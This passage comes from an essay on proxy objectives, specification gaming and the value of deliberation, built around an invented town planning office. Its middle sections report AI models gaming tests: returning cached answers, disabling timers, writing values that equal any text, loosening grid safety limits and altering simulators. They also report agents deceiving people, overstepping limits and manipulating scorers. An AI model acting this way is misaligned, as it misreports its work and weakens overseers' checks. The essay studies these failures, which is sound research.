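Today's procedure has a true value of 0 in every row. Actual Balance holds only if the town loses more than 0.2 in value for each day cut. If it loses less than that, the town gains overall from abolishing the period, though abolition is still a mistake if the office could have kept the period and sped up the checks.

Neth's conditions also require less precision about value. Minimal Balance only requires people to agree on which states are best. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states, but the ranking can be incomplete. Both conditions are therefore easier to use when nobody can assign a numerical value to a neighbour's daylight.

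Neth defends Actual Balance with Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. That is a good reason for caution, but it cannot show that Actual Balance holds in a particular office, because a procedure can outlive its purpose. Finding out whether one has requires evidence from outside the model.

### Objectives that mention everything

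Adding deliberation to the office's score may not solve the problem, because the score could still give it the wrong weight. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post from the research group Dovetail Research, and the related paper *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) examine objectives that rise with every feature people care about but trade one for another at the wrong rate. People might value 2a + b, for example, while the system maximises a + 2b. The group proves that for each state in which no feature can rise unless another falls, some objective of this kind ranks that state highest. The worst case is therefore as bad as the worst of these states. In their example, an agent buys ingredients for a restaurant, and its learned objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate, the agent gives up satisfaction entirely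 to serve more meals.

How badly the score must underweight deliberation before the system abandons it depends on the shape of the resource limit. In Neth's example, a score of 3x + y, where x is speed and y is deliberation quality, gives deliberation a third of its proper weight relative to speed. The system settles at a speed of about 3.91 and a deliberation quality of about 2.32, for a true value of 6.23 out of a possible 6.64. Deliberation falls to zero only if the score weights speed at least 19 times as heavily. A rough attempt to include deliberation works quite well here because each increase in speed uses more of the resource than the last.

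The permit office's limit is linear, S + D ≤ 60, so the outcome is all or nothing. The system removes the whole objection period if the score credits each day of objections with less than one day of waiting, and keeps the whole period if the score credits more. An office that set the credit at 0.9 would therefore lose the whole period even though its objective included deliberation.

Dovetail's results show that some bad objectives pass a given test. For instance, an agent controlling two railway switches might agree exactly with people about three of the four settings but give its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. The group does not estimate how likely training is to produce such an objective. The post explains that the usual approach, treating simpler objectives as more likely, does not settle this because the probability can be arbitrarily high or low depending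 on how one defines simplicity.

Adding deliberation to the score can cause the opposite problem, too much deliberation, if people want it mainly for the decisions it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach a very valuable goal through an intermediate step, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can get the large reward again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, the system gets a higher average reward by staying at that step permanently. Similarly, if an office rewarded its system for every day of consultation, the system could prolong consultations indefinitely.

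### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. Unlike theorems about omitted features, it does not assume that somebody can list the features. The paper studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. Its system knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

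They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* uses no information about the environment or about what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The best expected result from any such policy is the *contemporary value*. An *uninformed reward function* contains no information about what people want, but the system that optimises it knows the environment well. A superintelligent robot that pursued random goals would rearrange the world to suit them, and the results would likely be far worse than a robot on the floor. The best expected result of this kind is the *primordial value*. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two values.

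Catastrophe is therefore a result of competence. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to write a change that anyone would accept. Suppose instead that the agent is highly capable and is scored on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Like the permit office's objection period, the safety limits lower a score but protect something that the score does not measure.

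Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information I, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if performance is to reach the safety threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, W)

Here V is the safety threshold. W is the primordial value, which is the average of a result, plus half the standard deviation of that result. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and W. p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has an average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these averages.

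The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is, the system goes down its ranking until it finds an attainable one, which could be any of roughly the first million entries. Most of those entries must therefore be safe, and making them safe takes information about each.

With V = 0.5, W = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, which may take far fewer bits than fully describing a particular one. The terabyte figure applies only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily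 rare. They might be, since an outcome in this model is a complete record of future observations and most possible records are noise, but the theorem does not establish how rare they are.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. People seldom teach one outcome at a time. An officer who says that neighbours must always have time to object rules out many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to systems that generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between clusters. They argue that the requirement could be just as large, because similar outcomes can usually be reached in the same circumstances. They leave broader kinds of generalisation to future work.

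A proxy that is dangerous for a highly capable system to optimise can be beneficial when capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount improves on the contemporary value if optimisation pressure is low enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. In their model, a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies keeps the pressure down. The proof also requires that some of those policies would turn out better than others, so that a little information can help to choose between them. The result guarantees that a good level of pressure exists for some proxy, but it does not show how to find such a level for a particular proxy.

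Both results concern an objective that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. Many deployed systems have frozen parameters and do not explicitly optimise anything while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe, so their theorem does not directly predict the behaviour of a chatbot or coding agent whose training has ended.

### Whether deliberation competes for resources

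The proof about omitted features assumes that increasing any feature uses more resources. Deliberation fits this assumption only if it uses time, money or attention that could otherwise raise the score.

Deliberation sometimes adds no delay. Suppose the office's checks take 50 days and the neighbours read the plans during that time. The system then gains nothing by shortening the objection period, so step 2 of the proof fails. This protection may be temporary, because deliberation can become the main source of delay when the other steps speed up. If the system gets the checks down to 10 days, applicants spend the other 40 waiting for the neighbours, and the theorem applies to those 40 days.

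Deliberation can also raise the score, for example if early objections prevent long appeals that count towards the wait. Suppose the checks take 10 days and appeals add (50 − D)²/50 days to the average wait.

| Objection period D | Average delay from appeals | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 0 | 60 |
| 40 days | 2 | 52 |
| 25 days | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| 10 days | 32 | 52 |
| 0 days | 50 | 60 |

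A system that minimises the average now keeps an objection period of 25 days. Below that point, each day it cuts adds more than a day of appeals, so deliberation no longer uses resources that could improve the score, and the theorem does not apply. The system still does not take the neighbours' interests into account, because it keeps only the deliberation that saves at least as many days of appeals as it takes. A neighbour who loses her light but cannot afford an appeal has no effect on the average. The protection also depends on appeals remaining slow and available. If the system can shorten the deadline for filing them, it can avoid the delay without hearing any objections.

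The theorem describes the state that a system settles on if it keeps optimising and does settle, but it does not predict when any of this will happen. Neth notes that conclusions about the rate of change require further assumptions about the path the system takes. A system with authority to abolish the objection period might do so on its first day, while one that can only adjust the wording of notices might take years to have the same effect, and a court might restore the period in the meantime.

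One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold omitted features constant. With the objection period fixed at 50 days, the office gains 10 days from the checks and loses nothing. A referee objected that the world changes by itself over time, so a system told to keep a growing tree at a constant height would have to keep cutting it. Likewise, a system told to hold the number of objections constant would have to suppress the extra ones that a controversial plan provokes.

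The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always includes the features that matter most at the time. (Neth's own suggestions include stopping as soon as true value starts to fall.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee an improvement only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere when they adjust its objective. A system scored on speed can score higher by breaking both conditions.

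## Specification gaming: meeting the letter of the objective

The theorems about omitted features describe a perfect search, which no existing system carries out. Most of the evidence on existing systems comes from programming. Developers ask a language model to write or repair code and score the result by whether it passes tests. The tests are a proxy for working code, and a model can sometimes pass them with code that doesn't work.

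*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. When the score is a training reward, this is usually called *reward hacking*, though many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups several other failures with it as synonyms or near relatives, but some of them have different causes and remedies.

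An error can be just as unwelcome as gaming. If the permit system confuses two streets and sends its notices to the wrong households, the result is unintended, but it is not gaming because it does not improve the average wait.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the score measures the right thing but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose the office did score the neighbours' daylight, but all its training files came from a flat district where single-storey extensions never block a window. The system might learn to approve anything with one storey. It would score badly on a hillside, where single-storey extensions can block windows, whereas a system that games its objective scores well.

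*Reward tampering* means interfering with the score itself, for example by changing the dates the office uses to calculate its average. This meets the definition of gaming, but to prevent it the office would have to protect its records, since a better measure would not help.

Real cases can be hard to classify. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes two in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task allowed only a few operations from a software library, and models often scored well by using forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to do this or had lost track of the rule, so it left the task out of its count. In another task, models wrote code to read an answer key that did not exist. METR still counted this as reward hacking because the behaviour might have come from training.

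In the best-known early case, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through a group of reappearing targets and never finished the race. METR points out that this agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people were meant to play it, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

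### How training rewards a shortcut

Developers now train language models on many tasks that a program can mark. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works roughly as follows.

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. Training subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
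4. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a bug but can also pass by copying the expected outputs from the test file. The table shows the result of step 3 for three groups of ten attempts.

| Ten attempts | Average score | Honest repairs | Shortcuts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task: 4 honest repairs, 1 shortcut, 5 failures | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
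| Hard task: 1 shortcut, 9 failures | 0.1 | None | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Hard task, later in training: 10 shortcuts | 1 | None | 0 | None |

On the easy task, training encourages the shortcut as much as an honest repair, because the score depends only on whether the tests pass. On the hard task, it encourages only the shortcut. The nine failures may include a careful attempt that nearly worked and one in which the model stopped to tell the developer that a test looked wrong. Both score 0, so both become less likely. The first two premises of the general argument therefore hold for consulting a person during such training, because the score leaves out the benefit of asking, and asking loses a point whenever a shortcut would have passed.

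In the last row the differences have disappeared, so training no longer changes how the model handles this task, and the shortcut remains. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports this pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on programming problems with exploitable tests. The models that discovered the exploits eventually used them in nearly every attempt and hardly changed after that.

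Developers put a lot of work into removing such shortcuts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in a software package, and that installed another version of the package and read the source code. Xiaomi had a second agent attack its training environments, and kept repairing the environments until that agent found no working exploit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during one training run, some to repair broken tasks and others to close leaks. One public collection exposed the official fix in the code's history. An open MiMo environment held reference solutions on a separate branch, though it may not have gone through the screening that Xiaomi describes.

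Habits learned in training also appear in other settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, the second in each pair made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model gamed its tests more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the training, since much of it was programming and mathematics. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the original models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

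### How often current models do it

Gaming is hard to count because a passing result doesn't show whether the model solved the task honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by building tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a second one requires a different answer to the same question. The models could read and edit the tests, but had instructions not to change any, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

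GPT-5, then the highest-performing model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. In one conflicting task, a test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote a kind of value that counted as equal to any text, so both checks passed. Given a similar contradiction, Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how many times the test had called its function and returned a different answer the second time.

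These percentages don't measure how often models game ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. In METR's 2025 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where o3 gamed every run of one task. METR suggests this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the second set, which made it easier to bypass, though those tasks may also have been harder.

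It is still unclear how a task's difficulty affects specification gaming. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. But Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a repair task when the original task was easier. One explanation they offer is that even a shortcut takes some understanding of the code.

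Gaming also occurs outside programming. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model handles complaints from simulated customers, some friendly and some belligerent, and must end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. A model can raise its expected rating by leaving out the link for belligerent customers, and the researchers measured how much more often it did so for them than for friendly ones. As in the permit office, the score improves because fewer dissatisfied people have a say. The models they tested, mostly from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings.

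By mid-2026, gaming had begun to distort measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

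| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral choice.

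METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR summarises the findings in a *Progress Report* (2026). Agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks, and they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power, which suggests that the pursuit of a score is enough to explain most of the conduct on record. METR has also published a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. The catalogue also mentions more than 100 cheating solutions in METR's own evaluations. METR selected the incidents for their interest, so the catalogue cannot be used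 to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

An AI agent can try to influence its score even after it has found the answers to a test. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had already found the answers to their test when they turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them, she said.

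Cheating rates differ widely between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, on which the probability of cheating runs from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, rates on a tracker by the security company Gray Swan run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The two sets of tests differ, so a buyer can infer little from a single percentage about how a model will behave on other work. But the spread between models suggests that developers can reduce gaming a good deal.

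### Knowing what people mean

One objection is that specification gaming is a problem of older systems, like the one that steered the racing boat. A current language model would almost certainly say yes if asked whether a town's residents would want to keep their right to object to building plans. On this view, if a system understands the intended objective, gaps in the written one should not matter.

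The objection conflates knowing an intention with acting on it. A model knows an intention, in the sense used here, if it can reliably tell whether an action fits it. It acts on the intention only if that knowledge changes what it does. In the training example, the score depends only on the tests, so a model that knows what the developer meant gets no extra reward for acting on it.

METR's 2025 tests offer evidence on whether models game a task knowingly or because they misunderstand it. One task asked o3 for a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its shortcuts acceptable, so part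 of the gaming may have come from misunderstanding.

METR then added instructions to a task that o3 often gamed, and ran each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still gamed the task in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 gamed the task in 14 of 20 runs.

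These results leave room for other explanations. A model asked about its plan afterwards may classify it correctly without having considered the matter while it worked. METR also suggests that models might treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, and it concedes that the research scenario was contrived enough for o3 to see through. Still, METR paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who gamed a task in the way that models do. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

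Instructions had much more effect in *ImpossibleBench*. On the conflicting programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt but 1% of the time with the strictest prompt, which told it to stop, identify any flawed test and explain the flaw. The same prompt cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped much less on the harder repair tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that forbidding a specific exploit nearly eliminated it in a sales task but made less difference in programming. They add that real users seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid.

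Giving the model an approved way to hand the problem back to a person worked better. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a repair task by flagging it for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Without the flag, a model that stopped to object still had to work through its remaining turns while receiving more messages about failed tests. For the two OpenAI models at least, much of the cheating seems to have occurred because they had no proper way to stop.

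The objection is therefore partly right. A model's understanding of what people want can restrain it, which would defeat premise 4 of the general argument, but only if training or instructions lead it to act on that understanding. METR thinks more training in following users' intentions, across more varied tasks, might be enough. It also warns against penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming, because that rewards gaming that the monitor misses. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on programming problems but only 42–65% on repair tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted its instructions as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the excuse. A very low rate of gaming on a tracker could mean that a model rarely games its tests, or that it does so in ways the tracker doesn't detect.

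### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct

Most of the gaming described so far does limited damage, and METR called what it saw in 2025 relatively benign. It would be more serious if learning to game one kind of task changed how a model behaves elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it may. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking learned in one setting carried over to unfamiliar ones. According to Jose and Stastny's summary of 2025 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to exploit programming environments went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training.

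Jose and Stastny reproduced this kind of spread in the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and put hints in the instructions about exploits, such as ending the program before any test ran. They then measured misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario, a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the use of AI if one more human manager is caught breaking securities law, and it can fabricate the evidence. Average misconduct rose as the models learned to exploit the tests. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to exploit them, and it stayed low when the researchers patched the exploits before training.

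The five premises would not have predicted this. They concern actions that raise a system's score, and a manager losing his job does not improve the model's results on coding tests. The damage comes from the gap between the objective and what the trained model does. But the experiment used one model of moderate size, hints that pointed to the exploits, and invented scenarios that another AI model judged, so it shows that such spread can happen, not how often it does.

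Besides patching the exploits, the remedy that worked was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still exploited the tests, but elsewhere they misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to exploit them. Jose and Stastny's explanation is that ordinary training text presumably links reward hacking with bad character, so a model that learns one picks up some of the other unless the instructions break the link. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misconduct until a particular context triggers it.

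Jose and Stastny also tried to break the link before the reward-hacking training began. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own exploits. But after learning to game the tests, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, so a developer who had only asked about its beliefs would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models that had not seen the documents.

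## What deliberation contributes, and when it is only delay

When a model passes a test with code that doesn't work, something has plainly gone wrong. A permit system that abolishes the objection period is harder to judge, because some waiting achieves nothing and a town is better off without it. Premise 1 of the general argument is that the objective omits what deliberation is for, so anyone who relies on that premise has to say what deliberation is for in the case at hand.

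### Four functions

Deliberation may reveal errors, create preferences nobody held before, make a decision legitimate to the people who lose by it, and improve people's ability to judge. A measure of results captures some of these benefits much better than others.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic account of finding errors, argues that people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because few facts are clear without interpretation, and that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they are infallible. In the permit office, a neighbour may know that a plot floods every few winters, even though the file doesn't mention it. In principle, a measure of results could capture this if the office counted the buildings that later flood, crack or lead to a lost court case, and attributed them to the procedure that approved them. But that count would be available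 years later than the average waiting time, and it would leave out any defect that nobody traced back to the permit.

Preferences are harder to score. The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987) that people do not come to a decision with complete preferences, but form them partly by hearing other people's reasons. Suppose a resident has no view in January on whether her street should have more flats. By March she has read the plans, met a family who cannot find anywhere to live, and formed a view. If the office scores its decision against her January opinion, it is using an opinion that hardly existed. If it uses her March opinion, it is using a standard that the procedure helped to produce, so a system running the procedure could score well by steering her towards a view that is easy to satisfy.

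Predicting people's opinions doesn't replace deliberation. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a paper on technology for citizens' assemblies, discusses platforms that use behavioural data to build a synthetic population and predict what the public would think. It argues that the result of a deliberation is not an average of participants' initial views, because they use each other's objections to improve the proposals. Even a perfect prediction of their initial views could therefore be wrong about what they would think after deliberating.

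Legitimacy concerns the people on the losing side. Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Isaiah Berlin was less hopeful about agreement. He argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some human values conflict permanently, so people can lose a political argument without having made a mistake. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, concludes from Berlin's argument that democratic institutions have to give losers a recognised place from which they can challenge the decision later.

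The office could survey the people who lost or count their appeals, but both figures can improve for bad reasons. For example, neighbours who never saw the plans do not appeal. Two procedures can also result in identical permits even though only one gave the neighbours a real chance to change the outcome. Measuring the permits cannot reveal that difference, although a record of how the office handled objections might.

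Wichers's main example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. More than 5,700 participants used it to deliberate on subjects such as Brexit and immigration. They preferred its statements to those written by people, and the groups moved closer to agreement. Wichers objects that the designers had already made agreement their measure of success, whereas Habermas accepted that a deliberation may legitimately end without it. Her objection is to inferring from greater agreement that people deliberated well, and it does not affect the experimental result.

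Mill also defended deliberation as education, arguing in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that serving on juries and in local offices teaches people to weigh interests other than their own. DemocracyNext calls the abilities involved "deliberative muscles" and lists seven, including reasoning, dialogue and self-reflection. It borrows a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer to tell whether a tool strengthens or replaces an ability, which is to take the tool away and see what remains. An abacus passes this test because people trained on one can still do arithmetic without it.

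People's capacity can be measured, but only by examining the people and not the decision. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. A permit office that wanted to know whether its residents were becoming better or worse at reading plans would need a similar test, because it could not learn this from its permit records.

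DemocracyNext also identifies tasks that only delay deliberation. Automating transcription, translation and scheduling takes almost nothing away from participants, because they would not have learned anything from doing that work. Having a machine write the first summary of the evidence is a real loss, but one that may be worth accepting. Handing over the task of making sense of the evidence, or of meeting the other people, defeats the purpose of the exercise.

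### What the objection period costs

Finding errors is the easiest function of deliberation to price. Suppose a town's planning office receives 1,000 applications a year, and each day of waiting costs an applicant 100 euros. Fifty of the applications hide a defect that will cost 200,000 euros if the office approves the plan, and the 50-day objection period catches 80 per cent of these defects. The office could keep the period for every application, abolish it, or screen applications and keep it only for the riskiest 20 per cent. Suppose that riskiest group contains 90 per cent of the defects.

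| Procedure | Average wait | Cost of waiting | Defects missed | Cost of defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period for all | 60 days | €6.0 million | 10 | €2.0 million | €8.0 million |
| No period | 10 days | €1.0 million | 50 | €10.0 million | €11.0 million |
| Period for the riskiest fifth | 20 days | €2.0 million | 14 | €2.8 million | €4.8 million |

A system that minimises the average wait would abolish the period, which is the most expensive of the three options. But that ranking depends on what a defect costs and how many defects the neighbours catch. Keeping the period for everyone prevents 40 defects but adds 5 million euros in waiting costs, so abolition is the cheaper of the two if a defect costs less than 125,000 euros. Abolition is also cheaper if a defect still costs 200,000 euros but the neighbours catch fewer than half of them. If they catch none, the period is only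 delay, and it costs applicants 5 million euros a year.

Screening does better than both alternatives because it removes four fifths of the deliberation. On these figures, an intelligent system with a good objective would rightly cut most of the objection periods. Such cuts alone are therefore not evidence that a system is pursuing a bad proxy.

The saving depends on how well the screening works. If the office picked the fifth at random, that fifth would contain only 10 of the 50 defects on average, and the total would be 10.4 million euros. Screening costs less than giving every application a full objection period only if the chosen fifth contains more than half the defects. Checking this is slow because the other 800 applications should contain just five defects. If the office gave a random 100 of them a full objection period, that sample would contain fewer than one defect on average.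 A system that screens the applications and is also judged on the average wait can improve its score by calling more of them safe, and it could do so for years before anyone could prove it wrong.

The calculation omits a good deal:

- It adds the applicants' costs to the neighbours' as if the same people paid both. An applicant who saves 5,000 euros of waiting does not compensate the family whose cellar floods.
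- It treats every objection as correct. An unfounded objection that stops a good building also has a cost, and the table has no column for it.
- It assumes that applicants would submit the same plans whether or not anyone was going to read them. Some probably take more care when they know the neighbours will look.
- It values the other three functions at nothing.

We can set a rough threshold for the last of these. Compared with keeping the period for every application, screening saves 3.2 million euros and removes the period from 800 applications, a saving of 4,000 euros each. If the chance to be heard is worth more than that to the people around an average low-risk site, the office should keep the period for everyone. This seems unlikely for a garden shed. But someone who regards being heard as a right will refuse to put a price on it, and the disagreement is then political.

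### The dispute over friction

Writers on this subject use *friction* for anything that makes a decision slower or harder to carry out. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracy needs friction. Officials who raise objections, judges who block orders and administrators who demand reasons slow the state down, which protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Livermore thinks that even an elected government should meet some resistance from the people who carry out its decisions, whereas economists usually treat an agent who resists instructions as a problem.

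He separates *algocracy*, in which algorithms assist human institutions, from *algoarchy*, in which people no longer have places where they could resist. He thinks that having a person approve each decision does not prevent algoarchy if that person sits alone in a cubicle clicking a button. In one of his examples, an algorithm could speed up environmental permits and apply the rules more evenly, but remove the discretion that lets officials respond to informal local concerns.

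Wichers adds that whoever chooses an AI system's objective has already settled a political question. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) relay a case in *From Efficiency to Deliberation* from the Global Assembly, an international citizens' assembly. The algorithm that selected participants excluded people from the Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness, although climate change affects those states more than almost any others. Wichers believes that a better objective could not solve the problem. That seems too strong, since a voting rule also settles something before anyone votes. It matters more whether the people subject to a rule can change it.

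None of these writers defends all friction. Livermore accepts that some government functions can tolerate optimisation, and he thinks Albania's plan to let an AI system award public contracts may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem. William Gao points out that language barriers are also friction and keep citizens out of politics, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to an interview with the security expert. He therefore welcomes machine translation in the European Union, which has 24 official languages. His examples suggest, as a rule of thumb, that friction is useful when it slows the powerful but harmful when it slows other people.

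The first part of the reply is that real procedures may not work that way round. Consultation takes free time and confidence, and people who already own property have more of both. In *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer found that people who spoke at planning meetings in Massachusetts were older than other voters, more often homeowners, and mostly against new housing. In the invented town, a plan for forty flats would bring letters from the ten households next door. The forty households that would live there have no address on the street, so the office sends them nothing and consults only people who have homes about whether others may have them.

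Delay also gives power to objectors with a weak case. If they can obtain three more rounds of 50 days, the applicant pays 15,000 euros whatever the merits, and a small builder may give up. Obstacles do not favour good policies over bad ones either. Those that slow an unjust law will slow its repeal just as much, which suits whoever benefits from the status quo.

Consultation can also impose majority taste. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley imagines a town that votes on everything anyone wants to build. Eighty per cent of the residents are Catholic and ten per cent are Muslim, and the Muslims want a mosque. They would probably lose the vote, and the town would call the result democratic. Masley contrasts this *homogenising* democracy with a *pluralist* kind, which lets people with very different values live together without forcing one vision on everybody. He sees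 the same homogenising habit in campaigners against data centres who claim nobody wants AI, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. He thinks deliberation suits particular government decisions, but that extending it to the whole of life ends up requiring everyone to agree.

Masley argues from an invented town and Livermore from mostly imagined cases, so neither shows how often friction does good. They also disagree less than their language suggests. Masley's definition of pluralist democracy includes veto points, and Livermore wants officials to be able to favour communities that a majority might ignore. Both would have reason to accept an objection period in which anyone can raise a specific harm, such as flooding or lost light, and the office has to answer within a fixed time. A petition would not count as a harm, however many people signed it. The family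 with the wet cellar would then get a hearing, but neighbours could not block the mosque because they think it teaches a false religion.

For premise 1, the reply means that the existence of a consultation alone proves nothing. Someone has to show that this consultation period, with these participants, does one of the four jobs.

### Experiments that slow people down

Designers of AI tools face a small version of the same question when they consider whether making people pause before accepting a machine's answer improves their judgement. The experiments on this involve individuals doing short tasks with little at stake, so they provide evidence about how well people find errors but almost none about legitimacy.

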